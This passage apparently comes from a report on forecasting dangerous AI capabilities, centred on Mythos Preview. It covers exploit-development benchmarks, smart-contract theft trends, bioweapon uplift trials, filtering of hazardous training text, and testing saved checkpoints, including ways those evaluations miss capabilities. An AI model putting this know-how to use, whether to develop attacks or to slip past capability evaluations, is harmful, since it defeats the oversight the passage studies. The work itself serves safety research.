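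A forecast from compute would probably have underestimated Mythos Preview's capabilities. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster with this model than before. The recent rate was 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the trend. The rate is also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers. A scaling law fitted to earlier models holds the training method constant, so it can't predict such advances.

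A forecast of the specific capability would also have needed a suitable test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for developing attacks was hard enough to measure it. Two harder ones appeared within weeks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
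| ExploitBench, highest level of success | 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, success by the intended route | 898 | 15 | 157 |

At the highest level of ExploitBench, every other model scored zero on the standard software, though one completed 2 of the 41 tasks with its own private software. Someone with this benchmark in February would have seen only zeros and been unable to tell whether the next model would score 0 or 21. ExploitGym would have been more useful because Opus 4.6 already had some successes on it.

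The jump had precedents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that the amount of simulated money models could steal by exploiting smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) doubled every 1.1 months. They expected the growth to slow eventually, but Cheng and colleagues report a doubling time of 0.7 months for the newest models. A forecaster who trusted the 2025 trend would have expected more capable attacks, though perhaps not on browsers and operating systems.

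Even tests of an existing model can underestimate it. Outside testers evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview on AI research tasks, but Anthropic notes that the model had very little time for them, so the results are only a lower bound on what it could do. Abilities that take a long time to demonstrate may therefore be discovered only after routine testing has ended.

Anthropic could prepare for the next generation. It released the successor model in two forms: Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. The simple forecast that a new model will be at least as capable as the last one would have justified this plan. That forecast is probably the most reliable one available, but developers can't use it to anticipate the first dangerous model.

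### Will the next run help a novice make a biological weapon?

A forecaster who predicted whether a planned model would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon would have trouble checking the prediction, even after the model was trained. Anthropic has a similar threshold, for models that significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The company finds it hard to be confident whether even the finished Mythos Preview crosses that threshold. Anthropic's trials tested biologists with PhDs, so they didn't measure help to novices directly.

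Answering the question with the quantization model requires a list of the skills that a novice lacks, along with how often each helps to predict the training text and how many examples a network needs to learn it. A developer can search the corpus for relevant papers before training, but nobody has that list, and the rarest skills are the hardest to count. When many skills are necessary, modest errors about each one can also change the answer greatly. If ten skills are necessary and each independently has an 80% chance of appearing, the chance that all ten appear is 11%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 60%.

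The skill-graph theory suggests that a model could help a novice build a weapon without having read instructions for one, because it may combine skills learned from separate texts. Experts who tested Mythos Preview did find it especially good at bringing together literature from several fields. Forecasters can extrapolate the theory's main input, the reducible loss on relevant scientific text, only roughly, because nobody can observe the loss floor. Even an exact value would not show whether the model could help, because the theory allows some skills to lag behind the others, possibly including one that the novice needs.

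Loss on virology papers is the easiest input to get, because the papers are public. It might give a good estimate of what the model will know, but not of how much it will help. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 22%. Yet no participant in the protocol trial produced a complete protocol with the model's help. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave difficult laboratory work to do.

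Fitting scores from small training runs would be more direct. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes running companies' tests on smaller models and forecasting performance from effective training compute, which counts better methods as extra compute. This could work for questions on which small models already beat chance. In a trial with people, however, very small models would probably give no measurable help, so their results would form a flat line near U = 1. With about ten people in each group, a slight upward trend would be indistinguishable from noise.

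Safe test data are also scarce. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that seem to need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking such a substitute on other, similar tasks and accepting it if it explains, for instance, more than 25% of the variation in performance. A substitute that barely passed would leave nearly 75% unexplained, and researchers still couldn't test it against the real task. Detailed results may be hazardous, so outsiders often can't examine them.

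A developer could fit an observational scaling law to other companies' models, including ones much stronger than its own small runs. The regression proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues is a law of this kind, with the uplift trial as the harder task to predict. It would need comparable trials on many models, as well as benchmark scores for a model that nobody has trained yet. A forecaster could estimate those scores from an older or smaller model in the same family, but the estimate could be too low if a new method raises the family far above its trend, as happened in the Mythos case.

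The distinguishability argument depends on the length of the text that must pass as an expert's and on the judge's slowdown. With the length of a typical scientific paper and a slowdown of 53, it gives an upper bound of about 10^31 FLOP. This bound doesn't help with deciding on the next run, because the capability could arrive with less compute. Most experts who tested Mythos Preview already found it could save them meaningful time.

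### Removing hazardous text

If a skill's frequency in the training text determines when a model learns it, removing text that teaches the skill should make the model learn it later. In the quantization model, a network needs 100 times as much text to learn a skill after 99% of the relevant tokens are removed. That takes 10,000 times as much compute if model size grows in proportion to the text, as Chinchilla recommends.

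In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on questions about this material, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

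This is good evidence that, at least at this size, dangerous knowledge depends on the training text and not just on general ability. It also means two models with nearly the same overall loss can differ greatly in a dangerous skill, because the removed text is a small part of the corpus. A forecast based on compute or average loss would miss that difference.

The experiment doesn't confirm the quantitative rule, however, because any theory in which models learn facts by reading them predicts that removing the facts will hurt performance. To test whether the training a skill needs is inversely proportional to its frequency, researchers could remove 50%, 90% and 99% of the relevant text at several model sizes. If the rule holds, the model should need about 2, 10 and 100 times as much data to learn the skill.

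The filtered models could still reason about the missing facts when someone supplied them in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A novice with a capable model and a collection of papers might therefore get more help than the frequency of those facts in the training text would predict. A count of hazardous documents is better evidence of what a model will know on its own than of what a person could do with it.

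### The case for forecasts with wide error bars

An imprecise forecast can still change a decision. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $5 million to prepare before a run, and would prevent $100 million of expected harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. Preparing them is worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous model is above 5%, so a forecast of between 10% and 60% is enough for the developer to decide. A forecast of between 1% and 60% would not settle the matter, but it might still justify spending a little on a better estimate.

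Rough forecasts can also guide preparations that take a long time. If Anthropic or outside researchers had planned for a small chance of a very large jump in cyber capabilities, they could have built harder benchmarks before Mythos Preview existed. The forecast interval from Pimpale and colleagues for RE-Bench was nearly eight years wide, but it started in August 2025, which was a reason to have harder research tests ready by then.

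The forecasts for Cybench, OpenAI's biological risk rating and the smart-contract trend all underestimated progress, while the forecasts for SWE-bench at the end of 2025 overestimated it. These are too few cases to estimate a correction. Still, a developer who sees a median forecast of two years for a capability should probably prepare for it to arrive sooner.

The main objection to wide ranges is that they are easy to abuse. A company that wants to go ahead can point to the late end of the range, and a critic can point to the early end. It would help to decide, before anyone makes the forecast, what probability would make safeguards necessary. Wide ranges are also hard to prove wrong, so regulators would need many forecasts to find out whether a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true answer about 90% of the time.

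### Testing during the run

Developers can also save copies of a model during training and test those, instead of predicting the result from small models. These copies use the planned architecture and data, so only a short extrapolation to the finished model remains. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several saved copies and reported the highest score on each test. Trials with people take longer, so it ran those on one earlier copy that seemed to have similar capabilities to the released model.

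How often to test depends on how quickly a capability can appear. If a developer tests each time training compute doubles, half of the run's compute lies between the last two tests, and a skill could go from undetectable to reliable in that interval. Testing each time compute grows by a fifth would take about 13 rounds to cover the last nine-tenths of the run. Automated tests are cheap enough to run that often, but human trials aren't, so a developer could run the automated tests often and start a human trial only when the scores approach a level set in advance.

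Signals from inside the network might give earlier warning than test scores, as in Howe's forecasts of induction, but they can be fragile. In the same study, Howe also tested internal signals on grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms from networks that had learned the wrong structure. It gave no warning when Howe applied it to networks trained with a different method. A simpler signal still worked on those networks but was more prone to false alarms. Developers change their methods from one generation of models to the next, so they would have to check the alarm again each time.

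Tests on saved copies can also miss capabilities. A copy from the middle of pretraining has not had the post-training that may make a skill usable, so testers would need to fine-tune it first. Fine-tuning can also reveal some skills before they appear in ordinary use. Mistakes in the test software can hide capabilities too. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its software had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could use a million. It repeated the tests for Opus 4.6, and its conclusions didn't change. Mythos Preview also exceeded the thresholds on nearly all of the company's automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to show that the model was below the level of concern and had to rely more on the judgment of its staff.

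When a test during training gives a warning, a dangerous model may already exist, as with testing after training. The developer also has a strong reason to finish a run that is nearly complete, so it would have to decide before the run starts which results would make it stop.
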